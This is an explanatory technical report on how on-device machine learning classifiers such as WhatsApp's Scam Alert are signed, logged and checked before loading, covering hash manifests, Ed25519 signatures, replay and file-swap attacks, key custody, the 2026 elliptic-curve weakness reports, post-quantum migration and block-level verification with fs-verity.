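# Verifying machine learning models on user devices: signature checks and inspection of the weights

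## On-device classifiers and the three things to verify

An on-device classifier is a machine learning model that runs on a user's phone or computer and sorts content into categories such as "likely scam" or "nudity". Apple's Messages app uses one to warn children about sexually explicit pictures. In December 2026, Meta's messaging service WhatsApp released one that warns people about scams, and Google documents on-device detection for some of its message safety features, according to InfoQ's *Whatsapp Tests on Device ML for Scam Detection with Privacy Preserving Analytics* (2026). These models process private material, and users cannot tell from the screen what a model is trained to detect.

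Verifying such a model means getting evidence about it that does not depend on trusting the publisher. Cryptography shows which file a phone has loaded and whether other phones are offered the same one. The rest of the evidence has to come from people who study the model itself.

### The parts of a classifier

| Part | What it does | What a change to it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Fixes the sequence of calculations that turns an input into scores | Different results from the same weights |
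| Weights | Supply the learned numbers that those calculations use | High scores for different content |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into pieces and gives each piece a number | Different input to the model for the same words |
| Label list | Names the category that each score stands for | A score under the wrong heading |
| Threshold | Sets the score at which the app acts | More warnings, fewer, or none |
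| Inference engine | Carries out the calculations on the phone's processor | Wrong scores from sound weights |
| Surrounding app | Chooses what to pass to the model and what to do with the score | Use of the model on other content, or a report to somebody else |

The model assets are the architecture, weights, tokenizer, label list and threshold. The inference engine and the app are ordinary program code. Assets and code can reach a phone by separate routes. In a technical overview of August 2026, Meta explained that WhatsApp downloads its scam model separately from the app, so that improvements reach people without a forced upgrade. The nudity classifier Apple announced in 2021, by contrast, came as part of the signed operating system, and Apple ruled out any separate download or update in its *Security Threat Model Review* (2021). Separate delivery lets a company keep up with scammers who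 change their wording, but it also adds a route by which somebody could put a different model on a phone.

### One message, from arrival to warning

*WhatsApp rolls out Scam Alerts to flag scam-like messages from non-contacts* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of a stranger who writes on WhatsApp to demand a fee for a package the recipient never ordered. The recipient's phone decrypts the message. Because the sender is not a contact, the app then passes the text to the model, which Meta describes as a probabilistic classifier that uses linguistic signals and the structure of the conversation.

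In a typical text classifier, the tokenizer now cuts the message into words and fragments of words and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The inference engine runs these numbers through the architecture, combining them with the weights at each stage, until a single number *z* remains for the category "likely scam". A standard formula, the logistic function, converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

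*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

For example, if *z* is 2.6, the score is about 0.93. The app would then show a warning with a threshold of 0.90 but not with a threshold of 0.95, even though the weights are the same. Establishing how a classifier behaves therefore requires checking its settings as well as its weights.

Starks (2026) reports in *Meta debuts WhatsApp scam alerts, powered by machine learning* that when the model flags a message, WhatsApp pauses the chat and displays a note that begins "This may be a scam". The recipient can see where the sender is messaging from and which groups they share, and then block, report or continue. The sender sees none of this. Marking the chat as trusted removes the warning and stops further ones in that chat. That option matters because, as Pogorelec notes, legitimate messages can also trigger the alert.

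### Why the model runs on the phone

Some of the reasons for running models on the device are unrelated to messaging. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) review 71 works on attacks against on-device models and defences for them, and list privacy, security, response time and bandwidth as the motives for local processing. The data stays on the device, and the answer does not wait for a network. But the model has to fit within a phone's memory, processing power and battery, so developers usually train it on large servers and then compress it.

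The main reason for a messaging service to run a classifier on users' devices is end-to-end encryption, under which only the sender and the intended recipient can read a message. The sender's device encrypts each message before passing it to the platform, which cannot decrypt it (*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, 2024). A classifier on the company's servers would therefore have no readable content to classify. Providers that do not encrypt in this way have long scanned content on their servers. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) dates the first machine learning spam filters to 2003 and describes large server-side models used alongside thousands of human moderators, including 15,000 at Facebook. End-to-end encryption prevents both uses of server-side models and human moderation unless a user reports a message. Otherwise, automatic classification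 can happen only on the sender's device before encryption or on the recipient's device after decryption.

Several governments have pressed companies to adopt client-side scanning, which checks content on the user's device against a list or with a classifier and reports what it finds. Abelson and colleagues, a group of fourteen computer scientists and cryptographers, argued that such scanning defeats the purpose of encryption even though it leaves the encryption technically intact. They contrasted it with antivirus software and ad blockers, which inspect what is on a device on its owner's behalf.

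As Meta describes it, WhatsApp's scam classifier belongs with the antivirus software, because it warns only the user and no message content reaches the company unless the user sends it. Phones automatically send counts of warnings and of how users responded, but WhatsApp receives only approximate totals across many users. Client-side scanning could use much the same technology, though. A model trained to recognise political leaflets could have the same architecture, file size and place in the app as one trained to recognise scams. A person looking at the phone would see no difference, so verifying what the model detects requires evidence that doesn't come only from its publisher.

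### Scam Alert and Apple's 2021 plan

WhatsApp's classifier is called Scam Alert, and it stays off until the user turns it on in the account settings. Meta trained the model on patterns in scam conversations that users had reported. The company published the technical design in August 2026 alongside a limited beta test, and announced the general release on December 8, 2026. Starks describes the feature as fully rolled out on that day, whereas WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp announces Scam Alert on Android and iOS* (2026) describes a gradual release over the following weeks, beginning in countries where English is widely spoken. The design is unusually explicit about verification. An outside company signs each model version, a public log records it, and researchers receive the weights.

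Apple had met the same distrust five years earlier. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would check photos uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, for known child sexual abuse images. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), the phone would compute a fingerprint of each photo before upload and compare it with a list from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such material, and other child safety organisations. Cryptography would hide the result from the phone and its owner. Once an account passed a threshold, which Apple expected to set at 30 matching images, its staff could view reduced copies of those images, disable the account and report it to NCMEC.

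*The Broken Promise of Apple's Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (Canetti and Kaptchuk, 2021) reports that an open letter against the plan had more than 7,500 signatures within about a week. Apple put the plan on hold in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, later explained the decision in a letter covered by TidBITS in *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023). He wrote that Apple had found no practical way to build the system without endangering users' security and privacy. He also raised the problem of how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to look for political activity or religion.

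### Hashes, signatures and access

Apple's photo fingerprints were perceptual hashes, which stay the same when somebody crops a picture or turns it black and white. The hashes that protect model files instead change completely if a single weight is altered. SHA-256, the function that Scam Alert uses, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, and finding another file with the same hash is infeasible. A phone can therefore confirm that it has exactly the intended file by comparing the file's hash with the expected one.

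A hash identifies a file but doesn't show who approved it, so publishers also use a digital signature. The signer computes the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder approved exactly these bytes. Publishers commonly list the hashes of all the model assets in a manifest and sign the manifest. Neither the hash nor the signature shows what the model flags.

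To learn that, somebody has to test the model or look inside it. With black-box access, a tester can only submit inputs and observe outputs, for example by sending messages from a second phone and noting which ones trigger a warning. White-box access adds the architecture and the weights, so the tester can run the model on a separate machine as often as needed and trace how it computes a score.

### Four adversaries

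A check that stops one adversary may not stop another. An outsider, who has no standing access to the publisher's systems, tampers with a file on its way to the phone. An insider works for the publisher or one of its suppliers and can use their servers or signing keys. The publisher may act in bad faith or obey a government order that it cannot disclose. The user may also want to defeat the classifier. For example, a scammer can install WhatsApp and reword a message until no warning appears. Inputs crafted to fool a model account for roughly a third of the attack papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, and they found no paper on defending against such inputs.

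Meta's published threat model for Scam Alert's performance statistics lists suppliers, insiders and external attackers, but not Meta itself. Elsewhere in the same document, Meta makes the stronger promise that neither it nor WhatsApp can deliver a specific model to a specific user.

### Is this the file the publisher approved?

The main adversary here is an outsider, who could break into a download server and substitute a model that never raises a warning, or one that flags every message from a particular bank. Checking the model's signature before loading it exposes the substitution. The check offers less protection against an insider who can get a bad file signed, so Meta leaves the signing key with Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company.

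The user is a harder case because the check runs inside an app on a phone the user controls, and a skilled user can alter the app. Scam Alert users have little reason to do this, since they can switch the feature off if they dislike it. But a teenager with a nudity filter, or anyone subject to compulsory scanning, has a motive to alter the app.

### Does everyone get the same file?

Suppose a government orders a publisher to send one journalist a model that flags the name of a source. The publisher approves the file and obtains a valid signature, and the journalist's phone accepts it. An insider with access to the keys could do the same without the publisher's knowledge. No signature check can reveal this kind of targeted delivery, because the file's signature is valid.

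Apple's 2021 plan required that nobody be able to target particular accounts with a different list of images or different matching software. Apple would put both into the operating system, which it distributes in identical form worldwide, and publish a hash of the list that users could compare with the one on their own phones. Scam Alert cannot use that solution because its model arrives separately and Meta tests variants on subsets of users, so two phones may properly hold different models on the same day. The concern is then whether anyone can choose which person gets which variant. Meta's safeguards are a public log that lists every version before any phone can download it, and a random choice of variant that each phone makes for itself.

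### Does the file do only what is claimed?

A publisher acting in bad faith could give every user the same signed, publicly logged model with a hidden function, meaning something undisclosed that the model does besides its declared purpose. An insider might also add a hidden function without the publisher's knowledge by tampering with the training data. In either case, the model would pass the signature and log checks.

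The equivalent danger in Apple's plan was that the list of abuse images might include an innocent or political picture. Apple assumed this could happen through error or coercion, and proposed to use only fingerprints that at least two child safety organisations under different governments had submitted independently. Its staff would also look at the matches before reporting anyone. Canetti and Kaptchuk objected that neither the phone nor the public could verify which pictures the fingerprints represented. A careless or malicious operator at Apple might change the list, a rogue individual might corrupt it at its source, or a state might take over the whole system.

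The two authors thought that cryptography could fix part of this. Apple could prove, without revealing the list, that it matched the one NCMEC had supplied. Proving that the list contained only abuse images was much harder, because there is no algorithmic definition of such an image. There is none for a scam either, so although a phone can instantly check that a file has the right hash, it can't check that the weights are only for detecting scams. People have to inspect the model instead, which is why Meta gives outside researchers the weights and asks them to look for anything that serves another purpose.

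## How a device checks a signed model file

When Meta releases a version of the Scam Alert model, its servers compute a set of hashes and Cloudflare signs them. Every phone that downloads the version checks the hashes and the signature before loading the model. The process is automatic and involves no human judgement of the model.

### Preparing a release

Meta describes the preparation as follows. A server computes the SHA-256 hash of the weights, the tokenizer and the other assets. It writes these hashes into a manifest in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, and adds the model version and a timestamp. A simplified manifest, with invented names and shortened hashes, might look like this:

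```
{
  "version": 12,
  "timestamp": "2026-11-20T09:00:00Z",
  "files": {
    "weights.bin":    "7c1e...",
    "tokenizer.json": "40b9...",
    "labels.json":    "d25a..."
  }
}
```

The server then hashes the manifest to produce a 32-byte manifest digest. The digest depends on every byte of every listed file, because changing a file changes its hash, which changes the manifest. Meta sends the digest to Cloudflare, which signs it with a private key that Meta does not hold. The signed digest goes into the public ledger, and the files go to a content delivery network, a group of servers that hold copies for download.

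Meta names the weights and tokenizers but not the other assets, so it is unclear whether they include the threshold for showing a warning. If the threshold reached the phone outside the manifest, somebody could change it to suppress warnings without altering any file that the signature covers.

### How the signature works

Cloudflare signs with Ed25519, a scheme that uses an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Every Ed25519 user starts with the same point, *B*. The signer has a large secret number *a* and publishes the point *A* = *aB*, which is *B* added to itself *a* times. A computer can calculate *A* from *a* in a fraction of a second. Finding *a* from *A* is the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem, and the best published general method needs about 2^126 steps on this curve.

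To sign a message *M*, here the manifest digest, the signer derives a one-time secret number *r* and computes

*R* = *rB*

*k* = H(*R*, *A*, *M*)

*S* = *r* + *ka* (mod *L*)

where H is a hash function and *L* is the number of points that repeated addition of *B* produces. The signature is the pair (*R*, *S*). A phone knows *A*, *M* and the signature but neither secret. It recomputes *k* and checks that

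*SB* = *R* + *kA*

A correctly generated signature passes because *SB* = (*r* + *ka*)*B* = *rB* + *k*(*aB*) = *R* + *kA*. If anyone alters the digest, *k* changes and the two sides no longer match. But anyone who could work out *a* from the public key could sign any digest.

### The checks on the phone

The phone receives the manifest, the signature and the addresses of the model files. It first hashes the manifest's exact bytes, since even an added space would change the digest, and verifies the signature against the Cloudflare public keys hard-coded in the app. If the phone accepted a public key sent with the manifest, an attacker could send a forged manifest with a matching key.

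Next, the phone looks up the digest in the ledger and applies a freshness check, which should reject old entries. It then downloads the model files, hashes each one and compares the result with the manifest. This order keeps the phone from downloading a large file when the manifest is bad. If any step fails, the app refuses to load the model.

An attacker who corrupts every download can't install a model this way, because the phone refuses files that fail the check, but can keep the phone from receiving an improved one. Meta does not specify whether the app keeps using the last model that passed after refusing a file.

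### One altered weight

Suppose an attacker controls a download server and wants the package-fee scam from the previous section to pass without a warning. The attacker changes a weight in the model file from 0.5 to −0.5. In the common 32-bit number format, these values differ by one bit, so the file size stays the same. In a very simple model, where this weight is multiplied by an input of 1 and the result is added directly to the final number *z*, the change lowers *z* from 2.6 to 1.6. The score falls from 0.93 to 0.83, which is below a warning threshold of 0.90, so the user no longer sees a warning.

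If an attacker changes the weights but not the manifest or the digest, the signature still verifies and the ledger entry is still current. The device detects the change in the last step, because the hash of the downloaded weights no longer matches the one in the manifest.

The attacker could also replace the hash in the manifest with that of the altered file. This would change the manifest's digest, and the phone would reject the manifest at the first step because Cloudflare's signature is for the old digest. To get past that step, the attacker would have to make Cloudflare sign the new digest, for example by taking over the system Meta uses to submit digests. Once the new digest was signed and in the ledger, phones would accept the altered model, because hashes and signatures can only be used to detect changes made after signing.

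A dishonest publisher might construct two models with the same hash, one for researchers and one for a target. This is easier than matching the hash of an existing file, because the publisher can vary both files until their hashes match. It takes about 2^128 attempts instead of 2^256, which would still take about eleven billion years at 10^21 hashes a second.

### A swapped tokenizer

A model's weights work correctly only with the token numbering used in training. Suppose the attacker leaves version 12's weights alone but substitutes the tokenizer from version 11. If the old tokenizer gives "fee" the number that "tree" has in the new one, the model processes "fee" as "tree".

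Both files are genuine, since Meta produced them and each appeared in a manifest that Cloudflare signed. If Cloudflare had signed each file separately, both signatures would verify and the phone would load a combination that nobody had tested. Scam Alert's signature covers the whole set of files, so the phone compares the tokenizer's hash with the one in version 12's manifest, finds a mismatch and refuses to load the model.

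### An old manifest replayed

In a replay attack, the attacker sends a device an old model with its original, valid signature. Suppose scammers have found a wording that version 9 misses and version 12 catches, and they gain control of the server that answers phones' requests for a model. They send version 9's original manifest, signature and files. The signature verifies, every file has the right hash, and the ledger still lists version 9 because nobody can delete an entry. Only the freshness check can stop the phone from accepting the old model.

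Meta's overview confirms that the check exists but doesn't give its rule or an age limit. Commonly, the app compares the timestamp with the phone's clock and rejects anything older than a set age. A short limit gives an attacker less time to replay an old manifest, but the publisher then has to issue new manifests regularly, even for a model that has not changed, and a phone with a wrong clock may reject a valid one. Alternatively, the app can remember the highest version it has installed and refuse anything lower. This method needs no clock, but it doesn't protect a new phone, which has no earlier version to compare. It is also hard to use with Scam Alert's experiments, in which several variants are current at once.

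A publisher sometimes needs to return to an earlier model. If version 12 turned out to flag ordinary messages from banks, Meta could list version 11's files in a new manifest with a later version number and timestamp. Phones would accept the old weights because the manifest approving them was new.

An attacker can also keep a phone on an old model by blocking downloads, which no signature check can prevent. To guard against this, the app would have to stop using any model that had not been renewed within a set time. Meta does not describe such an expiry date for installed models.

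### A common format for signed models

Scam Alert needs to work only with Meta's own app. Models that pass between companies need a format that many tools can read, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has developed one called OpenSSF Model Signing. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes a signature file that is separate from the model, so signing does not alter or repackage the model. The signature file contains a manifest with a hash for each file, an optional section for notes, and a signature over the whole manifest. The manifest can cover datasets as well as weights, configuration files and tokenizers.

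The check also covers the contents of the model's folder. IBM, which signs models in its Granite family, tells users to make sure before verifying that they have not added, removed or modified any files. Its verification command excludes the files that the Git version-control system adds to a download.

The format lets the signer choose which kind of key to use. With a bare key, the verifier must first get the right public key through a trustworthy channel. A certificate adds a name and usually an expiry date. A certificate authority signs a statement that a given public key belongs to a given organisation, so a verifier that trusts the authority can accept keys it has never seen before. A company can also run its own authority or sign its own certificate, but nobody outside the company confirms the name in a self-signed certificate.

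Sigstore, a set of open-source signing tools and services, replaces the long-lived key with a login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the procedure. The developer or the automated training job proves its identity through OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "sign in with" buttons. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate for that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, and proof of the entry is distributed with the model. Anyone can verify the signature after the certificate expires, because the log shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid.

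A verifier must still specify whose signature to expect, since anyone with an accepted login can obtain a valid Sigstore certificate. IBM's command therefore specifies both the email address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's own login service.

Google recommends Sigstore as the default because the average developer would not want to manage keys and replace stolen ones. Sigstore's advantage matters most to people who download models from many publishers. WhatsApp has one app and one signer, so it can use a few hard-coded keys instead, which are simpler but harder to replace.

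### Who signs and who verifies

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The company calls itself the first major model hub to offer cryptographic signing. IBM still labels its signing experimental and warns that later changes may break it. These announcements by individual publishers do not establish what share of publishers sign their models.

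To check an NGC model, a user installs a Python package, downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and runs a command. NVIDIA also advises checking the hash of the verification package, in case somebody has published a fake under a similar name. NVIDIA does not report how many users go through these steps. The catalogue displays a "Signed" badge, but a user who relies on it is trusting the website rather than checking the file.

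Sigstore's developers accept that users may either verify a model themselves or leave verification to the hub. OpenSSF recommends verifying a model each time it is used, including when a developer uploads it to a hub, builds it into an application or trains another model from it. Scam Alert doesn't rely on users to do this, because the app verifies a model on every phone before installing it.

OpenSSF advises publishers to sign models during training, while NVIDIA signs just before publication, after it has trained, optimised and packaged the model. If somebody tampers with the files before NVIDIA signs them, the signature will cover the tampered version. Signing earlier leaves less time for tampering, but Google notes that the guarantee still depends on a trustworthy training system.

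### Who holds the key

The same mathematics supports different conclusions depending on who controls the private key.

| Key holder | Example | What a valid signature shows | Who could misuse the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | IBM Granite, through a Sigstore login | Somebody with access to IBM's Granite identity signed these files | Anyone who takes over that identity |
| Platform | NVIDIA's NGC catalogue | NVIDIA released these files | An insider with access to NVIDIA's signing system |
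| Third party | Scam Alert | Cloudflare received this digest and signed it | An insider at Cloudflare, or anyone able to submit digests as Meta |

NVIDIA publishes its own models and runs the platform that distributes them, but a catalogue can also carry models from other developers. NVIDIA illustrates its badge with a page for Llama 3.1, a model from Meta. NVIDIA's signature on those files shows that the copy came from NVIDIA, but not that the weights match the ones Meta released. Users who follow NVIDIA's instructions also fetch the certificate from the same service that supplies the model, so an intruder who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together. Users are safer if they obtained the certificate earlier or can confirm it through a separate source.

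Cloudflare's signature on a Scam Alert manifest shows less about the model than either of the other two signatures. It shows that the digest passed through Cloudflare. Meta submits only this 32-byte digest, and nobody can reconstruct the model from it, so the signature can't be a judgement that the model detects scams and nothing else.

Having Cloudflare hold the key still restricts Meta, because Meta must send Cloudflare a request for every version. If Meta held the key, one employee with access to it could sign a model without leaving a trace outside the company. But Meta doesn't describe any grounds on which Cloudflare would refuse a request, and a government could order both companies to cooperate. Apple's 2021 plan required organisations under different governments to supply its image fingerprints, whereas Meta and Cloudflare both have their headquarters in California.

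### Replacing a key after a theft

Signers replace keys on a schedule (rotation) and withdraw trust from a key early if somebody steals it (revocation). Meta's overview describes no procedure for either. Since the public keys are part of WhatsApp's code, changing them would normally require an app update. Meta refers to several keys, and Cloudflare could hold one in reserve so that most phones already trust it before it is needed.

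If a thief copies the signing key in use and Meta issues an app without the matching public key the next day, phones with the old app will still accept the thief's signatures until their owners update. The thief would also have to get the forged digest into the ledger and deliver the files to a phone, so the ledger limits what a stolen key can do. However, Meta directs users to a Cloudflare web address to inspect the ledger, and an intruder deep inside Cloudflare might reach both systems.

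Certificates expire, which limits how long the damage can last, and an authority can publish a list of the certificates it has revoked. Revocation works only if verifiers check the list, and the steps that NVIDIA gives its users do not include this check.

With Sigstore, a stolen signing key is useless once its short-lived certificate expires. A stolen login is more useful to an attacker because it can be used to get new certificates. The log would then contain an unauthorised signature in the company's name, but someone would have to be monitoring the log to notice it. Sigstore's certificate authority and log also still use long-lived keys. OpenSSF's *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (2026) lists a separate component, TUF, that distributes the trusted starting keys to verifiers.

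Revoking the signing key is a poor way to withdraw a bad model, such as one that flags the wrong messages, because it also invalidates every good model signed with that key. The bad model's signature remains mathematically valid, so the publisher has to issue a replacement and rely on the freshness check to stop devices from accepting the old version.

### The 2026 results on elliptic curves

In December 2026 the security of Ed25519 itself came into question. On December 2, the US government's cyber policy office (ONCD), signals intelligence agency (NSA) and civilian cyber defence agency (CISA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The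 weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting the software will not remove them. Neither statement named an algorithm, so they leave open whether Ed25519 is affected.

The NSA had meanwhile published more revealing technical advice. It told operators of national security systems to look for certain algorithms, including EdDSA, the family that includes Ed25519, and all elliptic curves except P-384 and P-521. The list therefore covers P-256, a curve widely used with ECDSA, the other main elliptic curve signature scheme. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit curves, including P-256 and the curve used by Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. He noted that the list did not include RSA, an older scheme based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

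In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) was less sure that the new advice pointed to an attack. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the NSA would recommend them again with or without an attack.

That explains much of the list but not the treatment of shorter RSA keys. Garrett (2026) points out in *What do we do with keys?* that P-256 is, by standard estimates, about as strong as 3,072-bit RSA. Yet the NSA permits 2,048-bit RSA where older systems need it and makes no such allowance for P-256. Garrett concedes that there is a possible innocent explanation: the agency may know of software that can use only 2,048-bit RSA, but of none that supports P-256 without also supporting P-384.

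He found stronger evidence in Google's announcement that its Chrome browser would stop trusting P-256 in the intermediate certificates used to authenticate websites, while still accepting 2,048-bit RSA there. The *New York Times* then reported that the flaw did concern elliptic curve cryptography, according to Tangermann's *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (2026). The newspaper's sources said that Anthropic had known of the flaw since at least October and that OpenAI reproduced it in November. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) adds that the flaw affects a weaker version of the technique and can be exploited without a quantum computer.

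Together these reports make a weakness in P-256 likely. The evidence against Ed25519 is less direct, because it uses a different curve of similar size and EdDSA might be on the NSA's list only because the agency never recommended it. Garrett still thinks it reasonable to suspect Ed25519 if the attack applies to elliptic curves in general. Only the small group with access to the findings knows what resources an attack requires. Valsorda thinks the official wording is compatible with an attack that is barely practical and needs great resources, which a few governments would be able to carry out before any scam gang could.

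SHA-256 does not use elliptic curves, and the NSA's list, as Valsorda quotes it, includes no hash function. A weakness in the curves would leave Scam Alert's file hashes and manifest digest intact but could make the signature over them forgeable. Every copy of WhatsApp contains the public keys, so an attacker able to solve the discrete logarithm problem for one of them could compute the private key without breaking into Cloudflare, then forge a signature that the phone would accept at the first step. The ledger would then be the main remaining obstacle, but a weak one if its own signatures used a vulnerable curve.

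### Moving to new signatures

The intended replacement is ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme, which means it is designed to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. It is built on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic and OpenAI state that their findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards. Anthropic had separately published results on lattice problems shortly before, but Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) explains that those attacks would need quantum computers that do not exist and would take longer than the life of the galaxy.

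RSA and P-384 could serve for a while, but Valsorda regards them only as stopgaps. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes stronger advice from Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027. That matters to WhatsApp because Cloudflare signs WhatsApp's models.

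Signatures made with the newer ML-DSA scheme are much larger than Ed25519 signatures. Cloudflare lists 32 bytes for an Ed25519 public key and 64 for a signature, compared with 1,312 and 2,420 for the smallest version of ML-DSA. One extra signature hardly matters to a phone downloading a whole model, but the size matters more to a public log that stores many signatures. Transparency.dev's *Simplicity through Transparency* presents a redesign of Sigstore that responds to the greater storage and data transfer requirements.

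Sigstore's format is flexible, but moving the project to a new signature algorithm will take more work. *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026), by Trail of Bits, a security company that works on the project, reported in January that most of Sigstore's ecosystem had ECDSA with P-256 hard-coded. The post describes how, over two years, the company helped make the algorithm selectable and wrote an implementation of ML-DSA. Sigstore (2025) planned to let users experiment with ML-DSA for their own signing keys first. The certificate authority and log also need new keys, because a forger who can imitate the authority can issue a certificate in anyone's name.

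For Scam Alert, Cloudflare would have to sign with the new scheme and Meta would have to release an app that can check it. Adding an ML-DSA key is not enough if the app still accepts an Ed25519 signature on its own, since an attacker could forge that instead. The app must either drop the old keys or require both signatures. Valsorda notes that authentication is secure only once the last vulnerable key is no longer trusted. For WhatsApp, this means that every phone must stop running versions of the app that accept an Ed25519 signature alone.

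## Where the check before loading can fail

A valid signature shows that a file had the approved bytes when the phone hashed it. But the score the model gives a message depends on the weights that reach the processor afterwards, and on program code and settings that the hash may not cover.

### The cost of hashing

SHA-256 processes a file 64 bytes at a time, so the time grows in proportion to the file's size. Because each step needs the result of the one before, a second processor core can't speed up the hashing of a single file. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) found that hashing a 14 GB model on a cloud server after the download added about 13 seconds, or roughly 1 GB per second.

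The table below covers three models at that rate and at a quarter of that rate, which allows for a weak phone. The middle row shows a real model, *scam-guard 0.6B*, which detects scams in texts, emails and chats and takes up about 0.4 GB.

| Model | Size | Time at 1 GB/s | Time at 0.25 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier with 25 million 8-bit weights | 25 MB | 0.025 s | 0.1 s |
| scam-guard 0.6B | 0.4 GB | 0.4 s | 1.6 s |
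| Language model with 8 billion 4-bit weights | 4 GB | 4 s | 16 s |

For a small text classifier, the delay is too short to notice. For a large model, the app can hide the delay by hashing the file as it downloads, because the network is slower than the hash function. In Kliukovkin's tests, this added less than 0.1% to the delivery time of 14 GB and 140 GB models. Hashing the 140 GB model in a separate pass after the download added 53%, because the file didn't fit in the server's memory and had to be read from disk again. A phone would have the same problem with any model larger than its free memory.

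Hashing during the download verifies the model only for its first use. An app that hashed a 4 GB model at every start could make the user wait 16 seconds, so developers have a reason to check once and trust the stored file afterwards. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) argue for checking before every use because an insider may alter the stored file. They found that an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function, to hash GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights.

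Sentry moves the hashing to a graphics processor (GPU), which can run thousands of calculations at once. It cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes the blocks in parallel, and then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, forming a Merkle tree. Sentry's fastest design was between 11 and 269 times faster than hashing on an ordinary processor. The largest speedup came with SHA-3, a newer hash function. With SHA-256, the speedup on the same GPU was at most 30 times, because Intel and AMD processors have built-in instructions for that function. The tree's final hash differs from the file's plain SHA-256 hash, so a publisher would have to sign the tree's hash instead.

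Spoczynski and Melara (2025) at Intel propose a similar design in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. They estimate that it would cut the check of a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. They also cite less than a millisecond per gigabyte, but this can apply only to weights already in the GPU's memory, because moving one gigabyte takes about 31 milliseconds at the 32 GB per second they give for the link between processor and GPU.

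Gan and Ghodsi tested workstation and data-centre GPUs, so their speed-ups may not apply to phones. A classifier as small as the one in the table's first row doesn't need a GPU for the check anyway.

### Changes between the check and the use

An app may hash a model file, confirm that the hash is correct, and then open the file again to load it. Anyone who can write to the file between the two reads can substitute another model, and the app will load it without an error. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, and it is easy to introduce. Spoczynski and Melara want to close such gaps, yet the sample loader in their paper reads the file once to hash it and then passes its path to the machine learning library PyTorch, which reads it again.

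If the model is small, the app can avoid the problem by reading the file once into its own memory, hashing that copy and passing the same copy to the inference engine. Android does much the same with small parts of the operating system when a phone starts, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot*.

Loading all of a 4 GB model might leave too little memory for anything else, so apps often map the file instead. The operating system then presents the file as part of the app's memory but reads each piece from storage only when a calculation needs it. If memory runs short, the system discards some pieces and reads them again later. It may therefore read some weights hours after the app hashed the file, and the calculation will use any changes made to them in the meantime.

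The gap lasts much longer if the app checks a model only when installing it. Kliukovkin describes a server platform where a restarted model server can reuse its downloaded files without a new check. The checks Meta describes for Scam Alert all happen before the app installs the model, and Meta doesn't mention repeating them when the app next starts.

Few attackers can exploit this weakness on an ordinary phone. Android and iOS give each app a private folder that other apps cannot write to, so an attacker needs either a flaw in the messaging app or control of the operating system.

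### Block-by-block verification by the operating system

Linux, the basis of Android, has a feature called fs-verity that checks each piece of a file as the system reads it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page, the system divides the file into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. With SHA-256, 128 of these hashes fill another block. The system then hashes those blocks and repeats the process until one block remains. The hash of that block is the root of a Merkle tree.

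For a 0.4 GB model, the numbers are as follows:

- 97,657 blocks of model data
- 763 blocks of hashes of the data
- 6 blocks of hashes of those 763 blocks
- 1 block at the top

The tree takes up about 3 MB, less than 1% of the model's size. To check one block of weights, the system hashes that block and the three tree blocks above it, 16 KB in all, instead of the whole file. It usually hashes less, because it records which tree blocks it has already verified.

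Once an app turns on fs-verity for a file, the file becomes read-only. If somebody alters the stored data by other means, reading the altered block fails, even if the app has mapped the file into memory. The system checks a block again each time it is read back from storage, so fs-verity also detects data altered by a storage chip with corrupted firmware. It does not protect the weights from changes an attacker makes in memory after the check.

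fs-verity keeps its hash tree in the same storage as the file, so an attacker with enough access could replace both, or substitute an ordinary file with no tree. Trusted code therefore has to confirm that fs-verity is on and compare the file's fs-verity digest with an approved value. The system can supply that digest almost instantly, whatever the file's size. The digest combines the tree's root hash with the file's length and other details, so it differs from the SHA-256 hash in a manifest like Scam Alert's. The manifest would have to list both values, or the app would have to record the digest after its first full check.

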